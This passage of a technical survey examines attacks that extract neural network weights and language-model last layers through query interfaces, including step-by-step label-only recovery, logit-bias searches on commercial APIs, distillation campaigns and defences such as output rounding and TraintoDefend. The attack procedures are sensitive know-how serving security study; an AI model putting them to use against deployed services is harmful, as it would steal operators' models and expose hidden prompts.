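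A better attack is also likely. An attacker could locate the exact inputs where the rounded output changes, as with the lender's one-decimal scores, whereas the students' method only counts multiples of the rounding unit. In the example, a two-decimal output changes from 3.00 to 3.01 when the true value is 3.005, and to 3.02 when it is 3.015. The inputs that produce these two values are 0.001667 apart, and dividing 0.01 by that distance gives the slope of 6. Finding each input takes a couple of dozen queries. This attack needs only two output changes on each flat piece, whereas the students' attack failed when too few changes fit between edges.

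### Recovery from labels alone

With label-only access, the output changes only at the decision boundary between two classes. This boundary is straight on each flat piece and usually bends where it crosses a neuron's edge, so an attacker can find the edges by finding the bends.

Suppose a network has three inputs. The edge of a first-layer neuron is then a plane, and it meets the decision boundary in a line. Two different lines in the plane are needed to determine it, and the plane's direction gives the neuron's weights up to scale.

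*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes the first attack on ReLU networks that used only labels, but its running time grew exponentially. In 2025 Carlini and four other researchers published a method whose cost, they argued, grows only polynomially with the number of neurons and layers:

1. Take two inputs with different labels and halve the distance between them until they are almost on the boundary.
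2. Find a second boundary point nearby and follow the line through both until the labels show that the boundary has turned away.
3. Measure the boundary's direction on each side of the bend.
4. Collect many bends, group those that lie on the same edge, and solve for the neuron's weights.
5. Work out on which side of its edge each neuron is on, then move to the next layer.

The last step was to walk along the boundary in both directions from a bend. The next bend caused by a later layer usually comes sooner on the side where the neuron is on, because the neuron tends to influence later layers more there.

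The method worked in principle, but the 2025 experiments relied on information that a real attacker wouldn't have, such as the network's internal states. They also skipped the full cost of grouping the bends, which would have taken weeks for a million of them. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, found a much faster way to group them. They tested it on a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, and used nothing but labels:

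| Layer | Neurons recovered | Queries | Hours | Hours with the 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64 of 64 | 21 million | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Second | 64 of 64 | 1.8 billion | 4.2 | about 1,480 (estimated) |
| Third | 26 of 64 | 4.9 billion | 6.6 | about 1,080 (estimated) |

These figures are for recovering the weights up to scale and sign. The second layer has only 4,160 weights and biases, yet the 1.8 billion queries would cost about $180,000 at Amazon's 2016 price. Any operator that monitors its customers would notice that many queries. Chen's team also recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small, classic image classifier, with about 2.1 billion queries.

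In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo achieved the first complete recovery of trained deep networks from labels, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They replaced the walks along the boundary with a calculation on bends that the attacker has already collected, so finding the signs usually takes no extra queries. On a network with layers of 128 neurons, this calculation got 506 of 510 signs right. They ran the whole attack on smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on images of digits or clothing. The copies gave the same label as the target on more than 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, which doesn't show how well they agree with it on real images.

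Results on harder tasks are much weaker. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, attacked two CIFAR-10 networks with code based on the 2025 attack. Their copies agreed with the targets only 56% and 58% of the time. Their code also read gradients and hidden values that an outside attacker couldn't see.

### Whether the cost is really polynomial

The 2025 argument assumes the attacker can find bends for every neuron. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute this for deep networks. They trained networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons on the same two kinds of image and fed them random inputs. They looked at the neurons in each layer that switched most rarely, and found that these neurons' chance of switching fell exponentially with depth. The number of bends the attack finds for a neuron is proportional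 to this chance. If a neuron is on for all but one input in a billion, an attacker who sends random inputs needs about a billion queries to see it switch once.

Neurons that are always off contribute nothing to the output, so the attacker can leave them out, but an always-on neuron affects every later layer. When Ito's team left one out of the ninth layer, the recovered weights in the tenth were slightly wrong, and collecting more bends reduced the error only up to a point.

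They infer the missing neuron's weights from bends caused by the next layer, which are easier to find. The copy then matches the target except on the very rare inputs that would have switched the neuron. Recovering every weight exactly can therefore take exponentially many queries, or be impossible if a neuron never switches, but a copy that is almost always right need not take that many. The 2025 team had noted always-on neurons but considered them rare. Both the problem and the remedy depend on the inputs used, because a neuron that never switches when given random noise might switch when given real photographs, which an attacker could also try.

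### A defence built into the weights

Rounding changes the output and leaves the weights alone. In 2025 Kurian and Aysu proposed a defence called TraintoDefend that does the opposite. During training, developers add a penalty to the ordinary loss,

λ · Σ ‖*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over chosen pairs of neurons in one layer, *w*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ are their weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The neurons in each pair end up with similar weights. Kurian and Aysu reasoned that such neurons would switch at almost the same inputs, so the attacker would measure a mixture of the two instead of one neuron's weights. They reported that existing attacks failed to recover the protected networks within 48 hours. The operator can return exact outputs, and the defence adds no computation when customers use the model.

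In November 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues showed in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that the defence had worked for a different reason. They made about 1.6 million small steps across first-layer edges in six protected networks. At step sizes up to about 3 × 10⁻⁵, no step switched two first-layer neurons at once. The neurons were similar but switched separately, and the attacker could measure each one.

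The old attack failed later, when it grouped its measurements by neuron. It treated two measurements as coming from the same neuron if enough of their weights, relative to one chosen weight, agreed. For a network with 784 inputs, ten matches were enough. Different neurons rarely pass this test in an ordinary network, but they often do when trained to be similar. In the four protected networks that Wu, Liu and their co-authors examined most closely, the attack merged every first-layer neuron with others.

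Their replacement, SimBreak, fits a single scale to all the weights that two measurements share and accepts them as a match only if the whole set agrees. It then checks the biases with the same scale. Recovery of the first layer rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks, with a relative error of at most 2 in 10 million.

These networks had two to eight hidden layers, each with 8 to 64 neurons. Wu and colleagues recovered the first-layer weights up to scale and sign, but did not carry out the remaining steps. But the first layer is the one Kurian and Aysu recommend protecting, so an attacker who recovers it has only unprotected layers left. The experiments used exact outputs, so they don't show whether SimBreak would also work when outputs are rounded.

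### How far these networks are from deployed ones

The largest network fully recovered in these experiments has one hidden layer and about 100,000 parameters. Chen's team tried one with about 935,000 parameters, but recovered weights only from the first two layers and used gradients to find the bends. The CIFAR-10 classifiers in the scaling experiments on adversarial training had between 6 million and 316 million parameters.

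The attacks also rely on conditions that many commercial services don't meet:

- **Inputs of any precision.** The attacker has to send numbers that differ by a millionth or less. A service that accepts ordinary photographs allows only 256 values for each colour of a pixel, which blocks such steps whatever the output looks like.
- **Precise arithmetic.** The attacks assume that the model computes with very little error, and the 2020 attack assumes 64-bit numbers. Operators usually run large networks in 32-bit arithmetic or coarser.
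- **ReLU-like neurons.** Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that their method doesn't work on smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which have no edges. Other researchers have since studied other kinds of neuron, but most large language models use smooth functions. Attackers have recovered only the last layer of deployed language models, by a different method.
- **A known architecture.** This condition is already weakening. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recovered fully connected ReLU networks from raw outputs without knowing their shape. They guess the width of each layer in turn. If the guess is too large, the recovered weights of the next layer end in a run of zeros exactly as long as the excess.

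For a large image classifier, these obstacles protect the weights far more than rounding does, and a rival would gain more by using 50,000 queries to train a copy. Operators that run a small ReLU network on numerical data and return its output in full have the most to lose. Rounding to two decimals would stop the 2020 attack and force an attacker to use a newer one, which needs more queries and so far produces a worse copy.

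## Restricting the scores of language-model APIs

Deployed language models are far too large for the attacks on small ReLU networks, but attackers have recovered the last layer of some of them using the scores that ordinary application programming interfaces (APIs) returned along with the text. Providers have since restricted these scores, mostly by withholding them.

### What the interfaces return

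A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each one, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The API returns the chosen token and sometimes the log-probabilities (natural logarithms of the probabilities) of that token and a few alternatives. Customers use log-probabilities to spot low-confidence answers.

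In an example from *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), one of Google's Gemini models labels the sentiment of a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant. It gives "Neutral" a log-probability of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293, which correspond to probabilities of 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004. The remaining 0.01 or so belongs to tokens that the interface doesn't list.

The main providers differ in what they offer:

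- Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, returns log-probabilities for between 1 and 20 of the likeliest tokens at each position. A user post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that a newer interface lacks the setting.
- OpenAI also allows up to 20, according to the code of AI SDK, a programming library for developers. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove the option from their requests unless they have switched the model's reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run without reasoning, so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can.
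- Anthropic has an interface for software written to work with OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* marks requests for log-probabilities there as "Ignored".

The number of digits is harder to establish. OpenAI's reference page *Create a model response* describes each log-probability only as a "number", and Dong's example shows four decimals because its sample code prints that many. Customers would have to inspect the API's responses to find out how precise the scores are. None of these pages presents rounding as a defence.

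### Why logits reveal the last layer

A language model's last step is a matrix multiplication. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a hidden vector *g* of *h* numbers, and the last layer computes the logits as

*z* = *Wg*,

where *W* is a fixed matrix with one row for each token and *h* columns. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096. Each prompt produces a different *g*, but *W* stays the same, so the logits can vary in only *h* independent directions.

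Suppose a tiny model has four tokens and a hidden size of 2. One prompt gives the logits (1, 2, 3, 0) and another gives (3, 1, 4, 5). The logits for any other prompt must be a weighted sum of these two. A third prompt might give (2, 3, 5, 1), which is 1.4 times the first plus 0.2 times the second. An attacker who sees this pattern in every new prompt's logits can conclude that the hidden size is 2.

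Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the same idea on real models. They sent many random prompts, put the resulting logits into a matrix, and computed its singular values, which measure how much the logits vary in each independent direction. With exact arithmetic, the number of singular values above zero would equal the model's hidden size. Rounding makes the others tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop in the values. On the open model Pythia 1.4B, the number of sizeable singular values grew with the number of prompts and stopped at 2,048, the model's hidden size.

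The same calculation gives the last layer up to a linear transformation. It splits *Q* into three matrices, *Q* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, and the product *U*Σ equals *WG*, where *G* is an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. Queries can't fully determine *G*, because the logits would stay the same if developers multiplied every hidden vector by some invertible matrix *S* and replaced *W* with *WS*⁻¹. Carlini and colleagues also found a way to narrow the ambiguity to a rotation or reflection, but it requires solving a system of roughly *h*²/2 equations, which is impractical for large models.

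### Reading logits that the interface hides

Carlini's team knew of no commercial service that returned all its logits. Several services returned the top few log-probabilities and accepted a logit bias, a number that the customer adds to a token's logit before softmax, for example to stop the model using a certain word. OpenAI allowed biases between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens per request.

Suppose the most likely next token is "the", and the attacker wants to know the logit of "zebra", which is 12 lower. Adding a bias of 20 to "zebra" puts it 8 above "the". Both tokens are now in the top five, and their log-probabilities differ by 8, so the attacker subtracts 8 from 20 and gets 12. This works with log-probabilities because the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

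If an API returns five log-probabilities per answer, each query reveals the logits of four tokens relative to the top token. For a model with a hidden size of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, recovering the full last layer would take about 51 million logits, or 13 million queries. Finding just the hidden size takes far fewer queries, because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than 1,024 tokens per prompt.

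Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

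OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. The team recovered the last layer only for ada and babbage. After they corrected for the unknown matrix *G*, the typical error in a weight was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised layer in their tests on open models.

An attacker who has the last layer still lacks most of the model. LLaMA 7B's last layer has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it, because the rest of the network isn't linear. But the hidden size gives a competitor a clue to the total number of parameters, which companies often keep secret.

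OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it reports, which blocks the "zebra" calculation. Google at one time limited how many log-probability requests a customer could make. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a forum post about Gemini 1.5, a user reports reaching the daily limit after three calls, while the attack takes millions of calls.

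Carlini's team then showed that an attacker can recover logits without log-probabilities if the interface accepts a logit bias. At a temperature of zero, a model always returns the token with the highest logit. If "zebra" replaces "the" as the answer once its bias reaches 12, its logit is 12 lower than that of "the". When the logits are within 100 of each other, halving the range 14 times finds each one to within 0.01. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had already described this search. By changing the bias on many tokens at once, Carlini's team reduced the number of queries to 3.7 per logit, which is still about 15 times as many as with log-probabilities.

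Rounding the log-probabilities has no effect on this search, because the attacker reads only text. The search's precision depends on how finely the attacker can set the bias. The operator can stop the search by ignoring the bias, as Anthropic does in its OpenAI-compatible interface, or by refusing a temperature of zero. Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature below 1 for Claude 4.7 and later models, and OpenAI tells customers to omit the temperature setting when reasoning is on.

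### What rounding would hide

Rounding adds a small error to each log-probability, which makes every singular value of the matrix slightly wrong. If the step between permitted values is *s*, the errors have a standard deviation of *s*/√12. For a matrix of *n* prompts by *m* tokens, random errors of this size produce singular values up to about

(*s*/√12)(√*n* + √*m*).

This is the noise floor. Directions in which the logits vary by less than this disappear among the errors, and the attacker can still see the stronger ones. With log-probabilities rounded to two decimals, *s* is 0.01, and a matrix of 10,000 prompts by 10,000 tokens has a floor of about 0.6:

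| Rounding step | Noise floor | Largest error in a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.006 | 0.005% |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 5% |
| 1 | 58 | 65% |

For comparison, suppose the logits have a standard deviation of 2 and vary equally in 2,048 directions. Each singular value would then be about 440, far above the floor even with a rounding step of 1. Real logits vary much more in some directions than in others, so rounding would hide the weakest directions first. The attacker would underestimate the hidden size and miss the parts of the last layer that affect the logits least.

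Something similar happened by accident with GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Its hidden size is 768, but Carlini and colleagues measured 757 because low-precision arithmetic had hidden the weakest directions. When they ran the model in 64-bit arithmetic, all 768 appeared, about a dozen of them much smaller than the rest.

The formula is only a rough guide, because it treats rounding errors as random and independent. A careful statistical test can also detect directions down to about half the floor. More prompts help the attacker too, because quadrupling the number of prompts doubles the genuine singular values but raises the floor by only 50%.

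An operator could round the probabilities instead of their logarithms. In Dong's example, "Neutral", "Positive" and "Negative" would become 0.98, 0.01 and 0.00 at two decimals, and nearly every other token would become zero. That hides much more, but only if customers can't use logit bias to change the scores. With logit bias, an attacker could raise each token's probability to about 0.5, where rounding to two decimals still reveals the log-odds to within 0.02.

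Carlini and colleagues rounded the weights of LLaMA 7B to 8 and then 4 bits, but did not test rounded outputs. They recovered the same hidden size with the same number of queries, which makes sense because rounding the weights doesn't change the number of columns in *W*. They also considered adding noise to the logits, which would make the logits less useful to customers. Finally, they found a way to disguise the hidden size. They widened GPT-2 Small's last layer with extra weights and fed those weights random noise, so that the model appeared to have a hidden size of 1,024. The extra weights were too small to affect its predictions much.

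Rounding may be more useful for protecting hidden prompts, the instructions that a company puts before each customer's message. Morris and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct a prompt from the probabilities of the next token. With the full set of probabilities from Llama 2 7B Chat, it reconstructed 23.4% of prompts exactly, while a version that saw only the model's text reconstructed none. Much of the information about the prompt was in the very low probabilities, which rounding to two decimals would turn into zeros.

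### What the top few scores leave open

If the interface returns only the top *K* log-probabilities and ignores logit bias, the attacker can't see the probabilities of the other tokens. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this leaves unknown by finding the largest total variation distance between any two probability distributions that fit the same API response. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tokens.

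Suppose a model has 1,002 tokens, and the interface shows two of them with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01. The other 1,000 share the remaining 0.09 in some unknown way, so the distance is 0.09. If the interface returned raw logits instead, the attacker would know only that the first token is 90 times as likely as the second and that no hidden token is likelier than the second. The hidden tokens could have almost no probability between them, or as much as 1,000 / (90 + 1 + 1,000), or 0.917. The general formula for raw logits is

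(*V* − *K*)*e*^τ / (*Z* + (*V* − *K*)*e*^τ),

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary, τ is the smallest logit shown, and *Z* is the sum of *e*^*z* over the logits shown.

Nie and colleagues measured both distances on 3,200 prompts, using a small Qwen3 model they had trained on school mathematics problems. With 20 scores, the average distance was 0.908 for raw logits and 0.176 for log-probabilities. The second figure is the relevant one because commercial interfaces return log-probabilities, though Nie and colleagues highlight the first. An attacker who combines answers from many prompts might reduce the distance further, since the analysis treats each position separately.

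They then tested what an attacker could do with each kind of access. Training had raised the target model's score on the mathematics problems from 4.0% to 44.6%. The copy started from the same base model, before the mathematics training, and the team measured how much of the 40.6-point gain it recovered:

| What the copy learned from | Copy's score | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, no access to the target | 7.4% | 8.4% |
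| Top scores on mathematics problems | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| All logits on mathematics problems | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| 2,000 solutions written by the target | 43.0% | 96.1% |

The top scores were barely more useful than ordinary text. An attacker with only the target's written solutions did far better than an attacker with every logit, because the solutions include each step of the reasoning. In the two middle rows, the copy had only the target's scores on existing prompts.

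The result depends on the task. When Nie and colleagues repeated the test with programming problems, the copy recovered 46.3% of the gain from the top scores and 44.4% from all the logits, so hiding most of the vocabulary made no difference. Text again recovered the whole gain. Nie and colleagues tested only one small model, and the copy had an advantage because it started from the target's own base model. They note that rounding would change their analysis, but they did not test it.

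### Extraction from text alone

Most attackers who want a language model's abilities have little need for its scores, because they can distil the model by training another on its written answers. Rounding the scores does not prevent this.

According to *Caliber*, Anthropic reported coordinated campaigns that used about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to try to reproduce the abilities of its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach, so a per-account limit would have to be very low to stop such a campaign. *Caliber* also notes that detection systems have trouble telling extraction spread across many accounts from heavy legitimate use. Providers set these systems cautiously to avoid blocking honest customers, so some extraction gets through.

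An attacker can also estimate some of the scores from text alone, by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each token comes first. Estimating a probability of 0.3 to within about 0.005 takes roughly 8,400 answers. A token with a probability of one in a million would hardly ever appear, so this method can't supply the full logits needed to recover the last layer. Withholding the scores therefore works well against last-layer recovery, though it does little against distillation.

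Providers can also withhold part of the text. Current models often reason at length before answering, and this written reasoning seems especially valuable to someone training a copy, judging by the 96.1% in the mathematics test. OpenAI's interface can return the reasoning in encrypted form, so that customers can send it back in a later request without being able to read it. Attackers have tried to get the model to reveal its reasoning in the answer, and OpenAI's safeguards against distillation are meant to prevent this. Attackers can still train on the final answers, which have to be readable.

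## How each defence affects the other attack

Rounding confidence scores is meant to make a model harder to copy, but it also hinders some evasion attacks. Some researchers think adversarial training, which defends against evasion, makes a model easier to copy.

### Rounding and attacks that use scores

In a score-based attack, the attacker starts with a correctly classified photograph and a perturbation budget. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) also includes a query limit in its definition. The attacker tries to lower the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, until it falls below zero and the label changes. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) distinguishes search-based attacks, which try changes and keep those that lower the margin, from attacks that estimate the gradient.

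Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the pistol's firearm score falls by 0.4 for each unit that one pixel rises. If the attacker raises the pixel by 0.0001, the score drops from 0.91374 to 0.91370. Rounded to two decimals, both scores are 0.91, so the attacker estimates a slope of zero. This is gradient masking, because rounding hides the slope without making the classifier more stable.

The attacker can take a larger step. Raising the pixel by 0.1 lowers the score to 0.87374, which rounds to 0.87, and the estimated slope is 0.04 / 0.1, or 0.4. Rounding makes this estimate rough, but a max-norm attacker needs only its sign. The step is larger than the usual budget of 0.031, but only the final photograph has to stay within it. Few single pixels affect the score this much, so attackers usually change many at once.

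Rounding hides more when the model is very confident. If a two-class model's log-odds are 10, its score is 0.99995, which rounds to 1.00. The rounded score stays at 1.00 until the log-odds fall to about 5.3, so the attacker gets no feedback for nearly the first half of the way to the decision boundary.

An attacker who gets stuck on rounded scores can ignore them and use only the label. One such method starts from a photograph that the classifier already calls a toy and moves it towards the pistol photograph until it is almost on the boundary. It then moves along the boundary to get closer to the pistol photograph, keeping only the steps that leave the label as "toy". Rounding never changes the label, so it has no effect on this attack. *Random Logit Scaling* acknowledges that its own defence, which randomises the scores but keeps the label, has the same limit.

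An attacker usually needs more queries without confidence scores. For a linear classifier, an attacker who has extracted the weights can calculate the most damaging alteration to an input without further queries. In the 2016 attacks by Tramèr and colleagues, withholding the scores multiplied the number of queries needed to extract the weights by 20 to 50, and rounding them should multiply it by less.

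The ratio may be different for neural networks. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as typically more query-efficient and more successful than label-only attacks. But label-only attacks often need so few queries that most operators wouldn't notice them. The paper proposes changing the scores so that the attacker's estimated gradient points in the wrong direction, and reports much lower attack success with no loss of clean accuracy. This defence does more than rounding, which only hides small changes, but it also keeps the correct label, so it shouldn't hinder a label-only attacker.

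### A watermark that survived rounding

The closest test of larger steps against rounded scores comes from a method for proving ownership of a stolen model. Aramoon, Chen and Qu (2021), in *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!*, describe GradSigns, which hides a signature in a network's gradients during training. The owner chooses a set of pixels and a secret table of random numbers *K* between −1 and 1. Bit *j* of the signature is 1 if

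Σ *K*ⱼᵢ*G*ᵢ > 0,

where *G*ᵢ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to pixel *i*, over images of one class. A penalty during training pushes each sum to the correct side of zero, and lowers the network's accuracy by about 1 percentage point or less on average.

If a thief sells access to the stolen network, the owner can check the signature through the thief's interface. The owner raises each chosen pixel by 0.0001 and compares the losses to estimate the gradients, much as an evasion attacker would. A 64-bit signature in a CIFAR-10 network used 384 pixels and at least 50 images, for a total of 19,250 queries. The owner can claim the network if at least 44 of the 64 bits match.

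A thief who knows about the method can round the scores to hide the changes. Aramoon and colleagues tested this on networks for CIFAR-10, house numbers and faces. When rounding spoiled the signature, larger steps recovered it, even when the interface returned only one decimal.

This suggests that rounding won't stop an attacker who estimates gradients, although the two tasks differ. The owner averages over many images, which cancels much of the rounding error, and can tolerate 20 wrong bits. An evasion attacker needs the gradient for one particular photograph, but can average over many random steps around it, and a rough gradient is often enough.

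### Evasion through a copy

The gun seller can also plan the evasion on a copy of the classifier. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, describe an attack of this kind that Papernot and colleagues published in 2017:

1. Collect a small set of inputs like the target model's and query it for their labels.
2. Train a copy on the answers.
3. Use the copy's gradients to alter the inputs so that they reveal more about the target's decision boundary, and query the target with them.
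4. Retrain the copy on the larger set, and repeat.
5. Make adversarial examples against the copy with white-box methods and send them to the target.

The copy doesn't have to be very accurate. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, tested how well adversarial examples transfer to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They made the examples with 20 steps of PGD on several different models. The table shows how often the examples fooled the target:

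| Model used to make the examples | Access to the target | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | Parameters | 13.5% | 31.3% |
| Copy designed to match the target's robustness | Labels | 10.5% | 24.6% |
| Attacker's own adversarially trained network | None | 10.3% | 24.3% |
| DFMS-HL copy | Labels | 6.1% | 14.5% |
| MAZE copy | Scores | 4.3% | 10.1% |
| DFME copy | Scores | 3.7% | 9.1% |

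The best copy had a clean accuracy of 77.86%, against the target's 82.57%, and its robust accuracy was about eight points below the target's. Its adversarial examples worked almost 80% as often as those made with white-box access to the target. Examples from the copies trained to match only the target's accuracy worked less than half as often as the white-box ones. Two of those copies had used the target's scores, so how the attacker trained the copy mattered more than whether the attacker saw scores.

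The best copy took about 38 million queries, or $3,840 at Amazon's 2016 price. But the attacker's own network did equally well without any queries, because the attacker had trained it on the target's training data. An operator who made extraction impossible would therefore still be open to evasion by anyone with similar data.

A copy's fidelity on ordinary photographs is a poor predictor of how useful it is for evasion. Liang and colleagues therefore also measured adversarial fidelity, the share of adversarial examples on which the copy and the target agree. In their tests on commercial services, semi-supervised training, which also uses unlabelled photographs, reduced the number of queries but lowered adversarial fidelity. Querying with adversarial examples barely improved ordinary fidelity but sometimes raised adversarial fidelity. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*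 (2026) adds that an attack can produce many copies with similarly high fidelity that give different answers to the same input. If rounding lowers a copy's ordinary fidelity by a few points, that is little evidence that it protects against evasion.

### Copying an adversarially trained model

Khaled and colleagues tested whether adversarial training makes a model easier to copy. They trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and house numbers, both normally and with added adversarial examples. They then queried each network with up to 50,000 unrelated pictures and trained a copy with a different architecture on the full scores. These are the copies' accuracy and their agreement with the target on house numbers:

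| Target's training | Target's accuracy | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 57.2% / 57.5% | 71.7% / 72.0% | 84.3% / 84.8% |
| One-step examples, budget 0.10 | 96.4% | 62.9% / 63.4% | 78.1% / 78.7% | 86.4% / 87.0% |
| PGD examples, budget 0.10 | 96.5% | 65.4% / 65.8% | 76.3% / 76.8% | 85.7% / 86.3% |

With 15,000 queries, agreement was up to eight points higher for the adversarially trained targets, but with 50,000 it was only about two points higher. Across all three datasets, Khaled and colleagues report up to 1.2 times the accuracy and agreement, using less than three-quarters of the queries. The results have no error bars, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

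Khaled and colleagues also trained their target models in an unusual way. They made the adversarial examples in advance and added them to the training set, instead of generating new ones as the network changed. The targets lost no clean accuracy on house numbers, whereas the TRADES models that Yang and colleagues trained on the same data lost several points. The experiment is therefore better evidence about adding altered images to the training data than about full adversarial training.

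*SoK* (2023), a survey of how defences affect risks they weren't designed for, lists theft as easier for adversarially trained models, but cites only one source. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, later tested the question on four datasets. They concluded that adversarial training often raises fidelity and may make models easier to steal. But their main table compares different training budgets with each other and has no copy of an undefended model. A separate experiment in the same paper does:

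| Dataset | Undefended (separate experiment) | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 99.1% | 95.3% | 96.4% | 98.3% |
| Clothing images | 92.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Faces | 94.6% | 87.9% | 89.1% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 83.9% | 79.2% | 86.8% |

Fidelity was lower than for the undefended model on all four datasets at the smallest budget, and on three of them at 0.03. The comparison is rough because the undefended census models in the two experiments differed by almost three points in accuracy. Fidelity for faces probably reached 99.7% because the target model was poor. At that budget, the target's accuracy had fallen from 82.9% to 66.0%, and a model that gives most faces the same answer is easy to imitate. The evidence doesn't show that adversarial training consistently makes extraction easier or harder.

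### Whether the copy is robust too

Khaled and colleagues also found that copies of adversarially trained networks resisted adversarial examples about as well as their targets did. They suggest this may be because the examples were made to fool the target and so fooled the copies less. That leaves open how well the copies would resist examples made to fool them.

Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples*, attacked the copies directly and got the opposite result. Their target was an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 82.9% clean accuracy and 47.9% under AutoAttack. They used 5,000 photographs and a million queries per copy. The last row of the table comes from Yuan, Chen and colleagues, whose target was almost identical:

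| How the attacker queried | Interface returned | Copy's clean accuracy | Copy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | Labels | 74.1% | 1.9% |
| Ordinary photographs | Scores | 75.8% | 0.4% |
| Uncertain examples | Labels | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| High-entropy examples | Labels | 77.9% | 39.5% |

Training a copy on ordinary queries reproduced the target's accuracy but almost none of its robustness. To copy both, the attacker has to query near the target's decision boundaries. Li and colleagues altered each photograph until the copy gave every class about the same score, then trained the copy on the target's label for the altered photograph. As a control, they used the same method on an ordinary network and got a copy with no robustness, so the first copy's robustness must have come from its target.

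Yuan, Chen and colleagues maximised the copy's uncertainty without requiring equal scores for all classes, so an image could lie between just two or three similar ones. They also generated all their images, so the attacker needed no photographs. The attack takes about as much computation as adversarial training, so the attacker mainly saves on data collection.

### Both defences on one model

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that applies both defences to one model and then tries to copy or fool it. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) surveys work that pairs adversarial training with watermarking, differential privacy and several other defences, but its list of defences does not include rounding. Waheed and colleagues leave tests of several defences at once to future work. Aramoon and colleagues tested their watermark against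 rounding and against further training on adversarial examples, but separately.

Duddu and colleagues propose that two defences conflict if the later one undoes changes made by the earlier one or blocks an effect the earlier one relies on. Rounding changes neither the model's parameters nor its predicted label, so by this rule it should leave adversarial training's protection intact.

The experiments by Li and colleagues also suggest that rounding would add little protection against extraction. With ordinary queries, withholding the scores lowered the copy's clean accuracy by less than two points, so rounding them would probably lower it even less. The attacks that also copied the robustness used only labels, so rounding wouldn't affect them.

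Adversarial training may weaken rounding as a defence against parameter extraction. Robust networks are usually less confident than ordinary ones, and rounding distorts the log-odds least when the scores are far from 0 and 1. An attacker solving for parameters would therefore get more accurate equations from the robust model. Adversarial training could either strengthen or weaken rounding as a defence against evasion, because a robust model's scores also change less when an attacker alters the image slightly, and rounding hides small changes best.
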